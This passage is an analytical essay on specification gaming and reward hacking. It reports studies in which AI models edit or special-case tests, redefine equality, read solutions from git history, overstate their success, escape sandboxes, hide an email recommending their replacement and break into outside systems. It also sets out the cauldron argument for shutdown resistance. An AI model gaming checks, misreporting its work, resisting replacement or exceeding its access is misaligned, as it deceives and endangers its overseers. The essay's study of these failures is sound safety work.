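Anthropic described this behaviour in two ways. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and notes that the benchmark scored it as a failure. It also acknowledges that similar behaviour could count as *reward hacking*, a common name for specification gaming by trained models, in other contexts. In the model's system card, a technical report, Anthropic refers to loopholes and to a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

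Both descriptions are reasonable. The customer gets a flight on the right day, and the airline gets paid for an upgrade. An airline that only wanted to charge more for flexibility might accept that, but one that wanted to prevent changes to cheap tickets would not. We can't tell from the policy which of these the airline wanted.

When Anthropic tested a policy worded to rule out every path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic separately corrected the airline tasks, and the model's score rose from about 70 percent to 87.8 percent. That rise doesn't measure how often the model used loopholes, because the corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks.

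### Surprises that nobody wanted

Many surprises are plainly bad, such as the GenProg variant that deleted its answer files. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a medical example with higher stakes, in which models learned to spot pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. This improves the score on scans from the same hospitals, because patients there are more likely to have the disease. But identifying the hospital doesn't reveal the condition of a patient's lungs, and the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

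Some expert testimony suggests that unexpected solutions are more likely to be harmful. Lehman and colleagues write that surprises in digital evolution probably arise most often because experimenters selected for something other than what they intended. If so, most surprises in that field are unwanted. But this is an informal judgement by people who collect such stories, and an unwanted result is often harmless. For example, when simulated creatures fall over instead of walking, their designer loses only an afternoon's work.

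Some surprises are hard to call good or bad. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, to favour a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them far too often.

### Coding tricks that developers now expect

The best measurements of bad solutions are of coding agents cheating on tests, which no longer surprises the people who build them. An agent asked to write a program that passes a set of tests may instead edit the tests, write code that recognises them, or look up the answers. It does this by reading files and writing text, just as it does in its ordinary work.

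In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, measured how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 engaged in reward hacking. It found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included a hack. METR suggests that the scoring function may have been easier to bypass on RE-Bench because o3 could see all of it, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

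In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. The code also switched off a step that the scoring program needed for accurate timing, so o3's program appeared almost infinitely fast.

A high pass rate on coding tests doesn't normally show how many of the passes came from cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions implied that a function should return 4, for example, a test might require 5. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that a model had cheated.

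GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve real software projects with many files, when one expected value in the tests was wrong. On shorter programming puzzles with the same kind of change, it cheated on only 2.9 percent. The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They changed what "equals" meant, so that every comparison came out true.
- They counted how often a test had called the function and returned different answers to the same question.
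- They wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the tests.

GPT-5 cheated less when its instructions were stricter. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, it cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent of the time under strict ones, which told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the larger projects, stricter wording reduced its cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

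Rates from 2026 vary even more. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task. They counted a violation only if there was evidence of a specific trick, of a deliberate choice to use it and of a connection to the grade. These are their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks:

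| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11 percent |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 percent |

These figures describe particular test set-ups, and Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the network or to old files. They counted a task as a violation if any of a model's passing attempts involved one. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains only a small part of the fall in the violation rate for Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 still had a rate of 67 percent on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

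Many of the violations involved reading the official solution in the project's git history (the record of its past versions), without changing any tests. Luo and colleagues also found that most of the new tricks fit categories they already had, which is good evidence that this kind of failure is now familiar even when the details are new.

The failure also occurs outside code. In one setting built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The model can hide that email by marking it "ignore". In another setting, the model can meet a sales quota by logging an invalid sale.

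METR judged the cheating it saw to be fairly benign, because it was easy to spot and the broken code usually failed in obvious ways. Cheating may be less benign elsewhere. Rogero cites a 2026 review in which the research company Transluce found models overstating their success and weakening checks on their work in real coding sessions. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases. Rogero also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. Cheating on tests was already familiar, but breaking into another company's systems to do it caused much more trouble.

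### An algorithm that did what it was built to do

An expected solution can also do serious harm without any cheating. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help, such as closer attention to complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study led by Ziad Obermeyer, examined one that affected millions of people. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

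Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 of care next year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, will receive $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need. These dollar figures are invented, but the study found that unequal access to care did reduce spending on Black patients, so at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

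The algorithm used the solution its designers had in mind, which was to estimate medical need from cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that cost was a common benchmark for need, and Obermeyer says there that the figures were easy to get and needed no cleaning. The racial bias may well have surprised the hospitals that used the algorithm, but they expected the method, and its familiarity probably made the result easier to trust.

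The main cases fall into four groups:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | Step counter, on the trails where it evolved; multiplexer program; unit distance disproof | Pneumonia models that recognised hospitals; deleted answer files |
| Expected | Organisms that followed the trail and took one step too many | Coding agents that edit or special-case tests; health algorithm that predicted cost |

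The airline booking belongs in the top row, but its column depends on what the airline wanted. The bottom-left group is presumably the largest, since it contains all the software that works as planned, but few people write papers about it.

### The same hack, with and without permission

Learning the coding tricks may also make a model behave worse in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Rogero adds that further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

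Anthropic then repeated the training with an instruction saying that these hacks were acceptable. The models still learned to hack but did not develop the wider misconduct. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 says the company has used this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, in many of its coding tasks since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about several possible hacks. One was to end the program before any test had run. The training went on until the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct in other situations, such as:

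- a simulated office where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it;
- a trading firm where it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules and gain influence as a result.

The five models that learned to hack without permission had average misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36, across ten measures on a scale from 0 to 1. The models that had permission to hack scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the wording of the permission.

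Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour but changed the prompts to ask for that behaviour explicitly, for instance by requesting code that worked only on the given tests. In all four of their settings, the models picked up less of the bad behaviour and still learned most of the useful skills.

In these experiments, a program that exits early has the same effect on the tests whether or not the prompt allows it. The difference is whether the hack goes against what the model has learned people want. Surprise can't explain the difference, because Jose and Stastny described the hacks to the models in advance and knew what to look for.

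One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for acts it represents as forbidden learns to disregard people's wishes more generally. Permission removes the conflict with those wishes, so the model learns less disregard for them. Another is that models are trained on a lot of text in which characters who cheat are also bad in other ways, so rewarding cheating strengthens the other bad traits too.

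A further experiment by Jose and Stastny casts some doubt on the first explanation. Before the training, they had models read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The models then defended this view in debates and approved of their own hacks. If the misconduct came only from breaking a known rule, the documents should have reduced it. Instead, after learning to hack, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than models that had not read the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct. Alternatively, the models may have repeated the new view without it affecting much else.

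Distinguishing between an act and a broken intention still helps with older cases. METR notes that the program that drove the boat in circles had no general knowledge of boat races or what people wanted from one, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Modern language models often can recognize when they are cheating. After o3 had planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time.

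Clarifying the instructions is a rough test of whether a model misunderstood or disregarded them, since a model that misunderstood should stop. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the airline loopholes when the policy stated its purpose. On one of METR's tasks, o3 planned a hack in 80 percent of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 95 percent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the increase could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly did not solve the problem. The same model can both misunderstand and disregard instructions. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 55 percent of the time with minimal instructions and 35 percent when told not to.

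### When surprise is a useful warning

Krakovna and colleagues see no objective line between good surprises, like move 37, and bad ones, like the flipped Lego block. They say a solution's place on the spectrum depends on how well the specification captured what people wanted. The ability to find a brilliant move under a correct specification also lets an algorithm find a loophole under a faulty one. They add that even a loophole is a good sign to a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

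This is convincing to someone who sees only the solution and its score, but less so to someone who knows what the designers wanted. Anyone who asked for stacked bricks can see that a flipped brick is a failure. Cases like the airline booking are harder to judge because the people who wrote the rules had not decided what they wanted in that situation.

Even if surprises can fall anywhere on the spectrum, there is a good practical reason to treat surprise as a warning: nobody has checked a solution that nobody foresaw. People have usually watched familiar solutions fail and written tests for those failures. Lehman and colleagues note that programmers write tests with human programmers in mind, so a test may never check whether a sorting program returned any numbers at all. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system for directing traffic whose designers never consider that the road software might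 have security holes. Those designers would have no reason to test for a solution that used one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all candidate solutions are bad, whether or not anyone foresaw them, and every good one passes the tests. The tests let through 5 percent of bad solutions of a foreseen kind and 80 percent of bad solutions of an unforeseen kind. Among solutions that pass, the share that is bad is then

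0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 5 percent for foreseen kinds, and

0.80 / (1 + 0.80) ≈ 44 percent for unforeseen kinds.

Unforeseen solutions were no worse than foreseen ones before testing. They are riskier afterward because the tests were poor at catching their faults. If someone then inspects the unforeseen solutions and catches 95 percent of the remaining bad ones, the share of bad solutions among those left falls to 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4 percent. After that inspection, there is little reason to distrust a solution just because nobody foresaw it.

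Real cases fit this pattern. Robert Feldt's aircraft brake and Hodjat's multiplexer both performed so well that their designers became suspicious. Feldt looked further and found the overflow, while Hodjat found that the program was correct. In the arcade game Q*bert, an evolved player raised the best score by a computer program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The score came from a bug that even the game's original developers had not known about.

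METR has tried using surprisingly high scores to detect cheating. On RE-Bench, its staff read unusually high-scoring runs by hand and also had a language model look for cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms. In a comparison on runs by an older Claude model, the two methods together found five real hacks. Checking high scores caught three of them, and the language model caught four. Checking scores also misses hacks that fail, and it doesn't help on tasks where many honest solutions already get full marks.

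The warning is therefore useful, particularly when a solution is easy to check, as the multiplexer program was. Rejecting every surprising solution would be a poor policy, because it would discard the multiplexer program and the unit distance disproof along with the faulty brake. The multiplexer team could test its program definitively, but nobody could judge the booking until the airline decided what it wanted.

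Surprise is much less useful for finding bad solutions that people already expect. Developers have seen so many altered tests that another one doesn't surprise them, even though the code is still broken. The health algorithm's behavior was not surprising either, since it predicted costs as its designers intended. The study found the problem by comparing how ill patients with the same risk score actually were.

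## Do these cases show that stronger optimisers will produce extreme effects?

Surprise is a poor guide to which of today's solutions do harm. But many writers who cite the surprising cases are more worried about future systems, and they argue that small surprises now point to large harms later. Written out in full, that argument needs five premises:

1. Optimisers regularly find high-scoring solutions that their designers did not intend.
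2. Stronger optimisers will do this at least as often, because they search more of the space.
3. Stronger systems will be able to take actions with large or irreversible effects.
4. Some of those actions will score higher than anything the designers intended.
5. People will not notice and correct the problem in time.

If all five premises are true, some stronger optimisers will produce solutions with extreme effects. The paused game and the toppling creatures are direct evidence for only one premise, that optimisers miss their designers' intentions. The other four need separate support.

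### A systematic tendency and a selected sample

People who argue that stronger optimisers will produce extreme effects say that the surprises are systematic, not bad luck. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the problem to computer security. Suppose a program has twelve minor faults that do damage only if triggered in one particular order. There are about 479 million orders, so ordinary users are very unlikely to hit on the right one, but an attacker can search for it. In the same way, an optimiser will keep finding strange solutions if those are the ones that score highly.

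The cases support the view that stronger optimisers will produce extreme effects, because the exploits recurred too reliably to be bad luck. Every AlphaEvolve run on one problem eventually produced an exploit, and Krcah's jumping creatures exploited their height again after a change to the scoring.

The cases don't show how common such solutions are, because Lehman and colleagues received 90 stories but no count of uneventful runs. Ninety surprises would be one in a hundred if the contributors had carried out 9,000 runs in total, but one in 100,000 if they had carried out 9 million. Lehman and colleagues suggest a future survey of researchers to find out how often surprises happen.

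The choice of stories probably also favours large effects, since a program that caused serious damage would have made the best story. The collection contains no such story, which suggests that large effects were rare in this kind of work. But most of the experiments ran in simulators, where serious damage was hardly possible.

Research on language models has a similar selection problem. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. They chose the studies partly for their influence, which they acknowledge probably favours striking results. Even so, they rate loss of control as only "weakly plausible", a label for the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event.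 Two of the studies provided evidence on reward hacking, including rare cases of models going from simple gaming to tampering directly with their reward. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use, and all of them tested models from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Larger networks and a blocked ramp

Krakovna and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting stronger optimisers to do worse. They argue that if a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted.

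Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this idea using the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each, they defined a true objective and one or more faulty proxies, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies, scored them on the true objectives, and made the agents' neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger.

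For five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular network size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

One sudden change happened in a task where cars joined a highway from a ramp. The true objective rewarded short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars they controlled, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

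An example with invented numbers shows why this scored well. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 22 metres per second, so the average speed rises to

(20 × 22 + 0) / 21 ≈ 21.0 metres per second.

The highway cars now need only 45.5 seconds each. But if the stuck car's journey counts as five minutes, the average journey time rises to

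(20 × 45.5 + 300) / 21 ≈ 57.6 seconds.

The proxy has improved and the true objective has got worse.

Some of the other falls are more debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger networks brought in social distancing earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because people might resent rules imposed before many were visibly ill. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which raised the patient's costs. The study priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A doctor might well prefer the larger network's treatment even if it costs more.

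In Riverraid, the agents controlled a plane, and one proxy rewarded them for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also earned more points in the ordinary game, so the extra capability helped in this case. Some agents used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, much like the program that paused Tetris.

The sudden falls make behaviour hard to predict, because extrapolating from the smaller networks would have missed them. Checking that the proxy and the true objective usually rose together would not have revealed them either, since in most cases they did.

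But the true score measures how far a solution is from what the designers wanted, not how large its effects are. A stopped car's speed is extreme, since it is the lowest possible, but the car only delays traffic on the ramp. Even a much larger network could not have affected anything outside the simulated road, because it controlled only the acceleration of a few cars.

### Newer models and the same question

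Pan and colleagues trained each agent from scratch on a single simulation. More recent studies use language models, and several find less gaming in stronger models.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Weak and strong models alike scored very well on the visible tests. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had a smaller drop on the hidden tests, but even the strongest models scored lower on them.

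*EvilGenie* (2025) also found that models that solved more programming problems generally hacked less. On ambiguous problems, o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate, but there were only nine such problems, so one problem could change a model's rate by 11 percentage points. *EvilGenie* adds that hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than declined.

These results may not carry over to other settings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games, and a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another. However, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after further reinforcement learning in all four of their pairs of models. Rates of cheating on coding tests have both risen and fallen between model versions.

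A likely explanation is that greater capability helps a system find loopholes but also helps it work out what people meant. Pan's traffic agents observed only the positions and speeds of nearby cars, so even more capable agents could not have worked out that commuters want to get home. A language model can read the specification, and *SpecBench* attributes the smaller drop in stronger models partly to a better grasp of the intended design, while noting that the incentive to pass the visible tests remains.

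So the claim that stronger optimisers game their objectives more is doubtful as a general rule. The wider argument could survive without it, because the total damage also depends on how bad each case is:

total damage = number of runs × rate of gaming × average damage per case.

If these cases became a tenth as frequent but did a hundred times as much damage on average, the total damage over the same number of runs would rise tenfold. The damage per case depends heavily on what a system can do.

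### Small environments or mild optimisers?

People who accept the inference argue, with good reason, that the solutions in the famous cases had small, harmless effects because the environments were small, not because the optimisers were mild. Murphy's game-playing program, for example, could only press eight buttons on an emulated console, so it could not have hurt anyone.

MIRI's talk supports this with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit did not use the capacitor on the chip, but used the circuit board's tracks as a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from nearby equipment and played it back. According to the talk, the same algorithm might have behaved as intended in a simulation. More solutions were possible in the real world, and even a very simple search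 found one.

This is good evidence that a wider environment leads to less expected solutions. It is much weaker evidence that those solutions will have extreme effects, since a circuit that picks up a faint signal is harmless.

Some AI agents now work in environments where larger effects are possible. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government site, and reached non-public files. The agent was carrying out a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). Information Age later reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

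The breach shows that agents have already gained access to consequential systems, but not that stronger agents cause larger effects. News outlets don't report the tasks on which agents stayed within bounds, so a list of incidents is as selective as a list of anecdotes.

### Filling a cauldron

Access to powerful actions matters only if those actions raise the score. The best-known argument that they would, even for a modest objective, uses an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and causes a flood. Yudkowsky used it in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, and Soares works through it in another version of the 2017 talk, *intro to caring about ai alignment as an ea cause*.

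If the broom earns a point for every bucket it pours, the flood is easy to explain. So suppose Mickey is more careful and gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Extra water now earns nothing. But the broom can't be certain that any plan will work, so it chooses the plan with the highest expected score. If P is the probability that the cauldron ends up full, that score is

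1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P.

The objective has only two values, but P can always get a little closer to 1. Suppose that after four buckets there is a 0.06 percent chance of a leak, a 0.03 percent chance that too much water evaporates, and a 0.01 percent chance that somebody empties the cauldron. These figures are invented, and the broom has three plans:

| Plan | What can still go wrong | Expected score |
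|---|---|---|
| Add four buckets and shut down | leak, evaporation, interference | 0.9990 |
| Stay and top up the water | interference | 0.9999 |
| Top up the water and lock everyone out | nothing | 1.0000 |

A broom that maximises its expected score locks everyone out. In Soares's version, a broom with a 99.9 percent chance of success will always look for ways to use spare resources to raise that chance. It also has a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off, because it couldn't refill anything afterwards. MIRI's talk extends this to most objectives, since staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any task. This reasoning connects optimisation to large effects much more directly than the anecdotes do.

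The conclusion depends on what the score leaves out, as it did with the widget machine that had a target of 15. Locking the doors adds only 0.0001 to the score, so with a penalty of 0.001 for interfering with people, the broom would top up the water and leave the doors unlocked. The hard part is writing a penalty that covers every harmful action, including those nobody has thought of.

The optimiser also has to be able to tell the plans apart. Suppose a genetic algorithm scored each plan on 100 trials. The four-bucket plan would have about a 90 percent chance of a perfect score, and the topping-up plan about a 99 percent chance. Both would usually score perfectly, so selection would only weakly favour the more elaborate plan. A planner that calculated the probabilities could detect the difference at once. The cauldron argument therefore applies best to planners with accurate models of the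 world, which few of the famous cases involved.

Even a planner might stop early, because in this example topping up the water removes nine-tenths of the risk and the drastic step adds the least benefit. Soares calls the broom's method "sorta-argmax" because a realistic search looks for a high score but may not find the highest.

A milder form of the same pressure did appear in digital evolution. When researchers evolved computer programs, the programs kept growing until they slowed the experiment drastically, although the objective did not reward length. Lehman and colleagues explain that much of the added code only protected the rest. If a program has ten working instructions and no others, a random change always hits one of them. If it also has 990 useless instructions, the chance falls to 1 percent. The programs became less likely to be damaged in copying by using far more memory and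 processor time, much as the broom makes success more certain by doing more work. Here, though, the gain was large and the only drawback was the extra computing time.

A system can have large effects without searching for near-certainty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Pan's results and earlier gaming examples, then gives hypothetical examples involving more capable systems. A system rewarded for stock market profits might manipulate the market illegally, and one rewarded for new scientific findings might falsify its data. Both are plausible because people already do these things. Neither solution would surprise anyone, but the effects would be large because markets and science matter to many people.

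### Noticed and fixed

Another objection is that people noticed most of the famous exploits and fixed them. In every GenProg case that Lehman and colleagues describe, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. Lehman and colleagues add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do.

Some fixes took several attempts, and others never worked. The physicists ended the collaboration after the carbon search exploited a second fault in their model. Charles Ofria struggled for longer to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

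The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones. Programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so a program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line in the normal environment. Although these programs were very simple, they evolved to pass a test meant to remove them.

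Researchers can try again only if the first failure does limited damage. Ofria could restart the experiment as often as necessary, which would be impossible after an irreversible loss. MIRI's talk compares advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can repair from Earth only while its antenna, receiver and the software that installs updates still work.

Outsiders may also learn of a problem late. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that months passed before OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach. The delay doesn't show when OpenAI noticed the breach, but the Australian government could hardly respond before it knew.

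However, there is evidence that a developer can reduce this kind of behaviour while making a model more capable. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain what a program does, and tested whether its models would go outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was also better at finding software vulnerabilities. This suggests that greater capability does not by itself make models stray more often.

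The model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a separate set of behavioural audits. In 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits don't show how much of the fall in the sandbox tests was genuine, but they are a good reason to doubt that all of it was.

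Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, the same concern that Pan's phase transitions raised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

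### Changing the actions and keeping the optimiser

The famous cases fit two readings equally well. Optimisers may often miss their designers' intentions but have no general tendency towards large effects, or they may be prone to large effects that their environments didn't allow. An experiment could help tell which reading is right by keeping the optimiser the same and changing what its environment allows it to do.

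Pan and colleagues came close to this in one of their traffic experiments. They kept the network the same size and varied how coarsely they rounded the acceleration it chose. Rounding to the nearest whole number turned a choice of 0.3 into 0, for example, while rounding to the nearest tenth left it at 0.3. With finer control, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true score fell. So the available actions can matter even when the network doesn't grow, although finer control of a car is not the same as access to more powerful actions.

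A more direct test could use a simulated office. An agent would do the same task twice, first with only the tools it needed and then with extra powers, such as deleting shared records or shutting down other people's programs. The researchers would count the records it permanently destroyed, then repeat the test with a stronger agent. The two readings predict different results, shown here with invented averages:

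| Agent | Records lost with task tools only | Records lost with extra powers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 1 | 5 |
| Stronger agent, if it has no tendency towards large effects | 1 | 5 |
| Stronger agent, if small environments were holding it back | 1 | 50 |

The weaker agent's increase from 1 to 5 might just reflect accidents, since an agent with more powers has more ways to make mistakes. An agent that acted at random would show how much damage to expect by chance.

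The researchers could also vary how much the destructive actions added to the score. If an agent deleted records only when this greatly improved its score, it would be gaming its objective in a familiar way, but deleting them to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would be strong evidence for the cauldron argument. The researchers would need to report every run, including the uneventful ones, and use many different tasks, because behaviour in one setting may not predict behaviour in another.

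A simulated office might still produce misleading results if the agent could tell it was simulated. A more realistic test would help, but it would also bring the damage closer to what would happen in a real office. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to run tests realistic enough to settle the matter for the most dangerous properties.

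## Which safeguards address which kind of extremity?

Developers have to choose safeguards without knowing whether small environments have been holding their systems back. The right choice depends on the kind of extremity they are worried about, because each of the common safeguards compares a solution with something different:

| Safeguard | What it compares a solution with | Kind of extremity it addresses | A case it would miss |
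|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a quantity | a permitted range | in value | flipped Lego block |
| Patch to the objective | exploits that people have already seen | any kind, once someone has noticed it | the next exploit |
| Side-effect penalty | what would have happened if the system had done nothing | in effect | paused game of Tetris |
| Staying close to a reference distribution | ordinary behaviour | relative to expectations | health algorithm that predicted cost |
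| Approval of each step in advance | what a supervisor can foresee | relative to expectations | a cheat that takes only one step |

### Limits and patches

Limits are the obvious remedy for extreme values. If the optical specification had banned lenses thicker than 10 centimetres, the search could not have returned one 20 metres thick. If thicker glass improved the score, the search would probably have returned a lens exactly 10 centimetres thick, which is still at the limit but usable. But limits only work on quantities the program records correctly. A cap on the recorded force in Robert Feldt's brake simulator would have missed the enormous forces, because the simulator recorded them as zero.

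A patch changes the objective after someone has seen an exploit, but the new objective can be exploited too. When Peter Krcah's jumping creatures were scored on their centre of gravity, some evolved into motionless towers. When they were then scored instead on the block that started lowest, they evolved into poles that somersaulted.

The somersaults scored as excellent jumps, and Lehman and colleagues report that Krcah found the trick by watching the creatures. If the nearly tenfold improvement is relative to the typical 7-centimetre jump, the foot rose about 70 centimetres, and a pole of roughly that length could raise its foot that far by turning upside down.

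Both scores tracked a single point on the body, but in a real jump the whole body leaves the ground. Krcah could instead have tracked the body's lowest point at each moment, so that towers and somersaults would score zero while any part touched the floor. Even that score would reward creatures like Karl Sims's, which launched themselves by knocking two corners together.

The carbon search went the same way, exploiting a second fault once the physicists had patched the first.

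*Nearest unblocked* argues that this pattern is predictable. An optimiser chose the banned solution because it scored well, and similar solutions probably score well for the same reason, so the best remaining option is often very similar to the banned one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase while rushing. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one.

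The argument has three conditions:

- The system chooses actions by their results, so a similar action with the same result is just as attractive.
- There are too many similar actions for anyone to list them all.
- The system has no complete definition of what people value in that setting.

In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. A chess program has a complete definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching that definition. Real-world problems rarely allow such a check or have such a complete definition. A commenter on the vase essay gives a real case from a naval wargame, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko generated strategies and several times found one close to its previous strategy after the rules changed.

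Yet patching has often worked. Sims let creatures collapse before measuring their speed, Ellefsen and colleagues randomised the order of food and poison, and Charles Ofria eventually tracked copying rates in the programs' normal environment. Each of these fixes removed the source of the advantage. After Sims's change, a tall creature gained nothing by falling, whereas a ban on tall creatures might have led to slightly shorter ones that also fell over. The first carbon patch, by contrast, seems to have blocked one arrangement and left the model's other faults in place.

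The vase essay also suggests having the system infer the general rule behind a set of patches. A robot told not to break white, blue or red vases might conclude that it shouldn't break vases. One commenter points out that this works only when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole. It fails if people reward a robot by pressing a button, for example, because "get the button pressed" is a simpler rule than "do what people want".

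### Penalties on side effects

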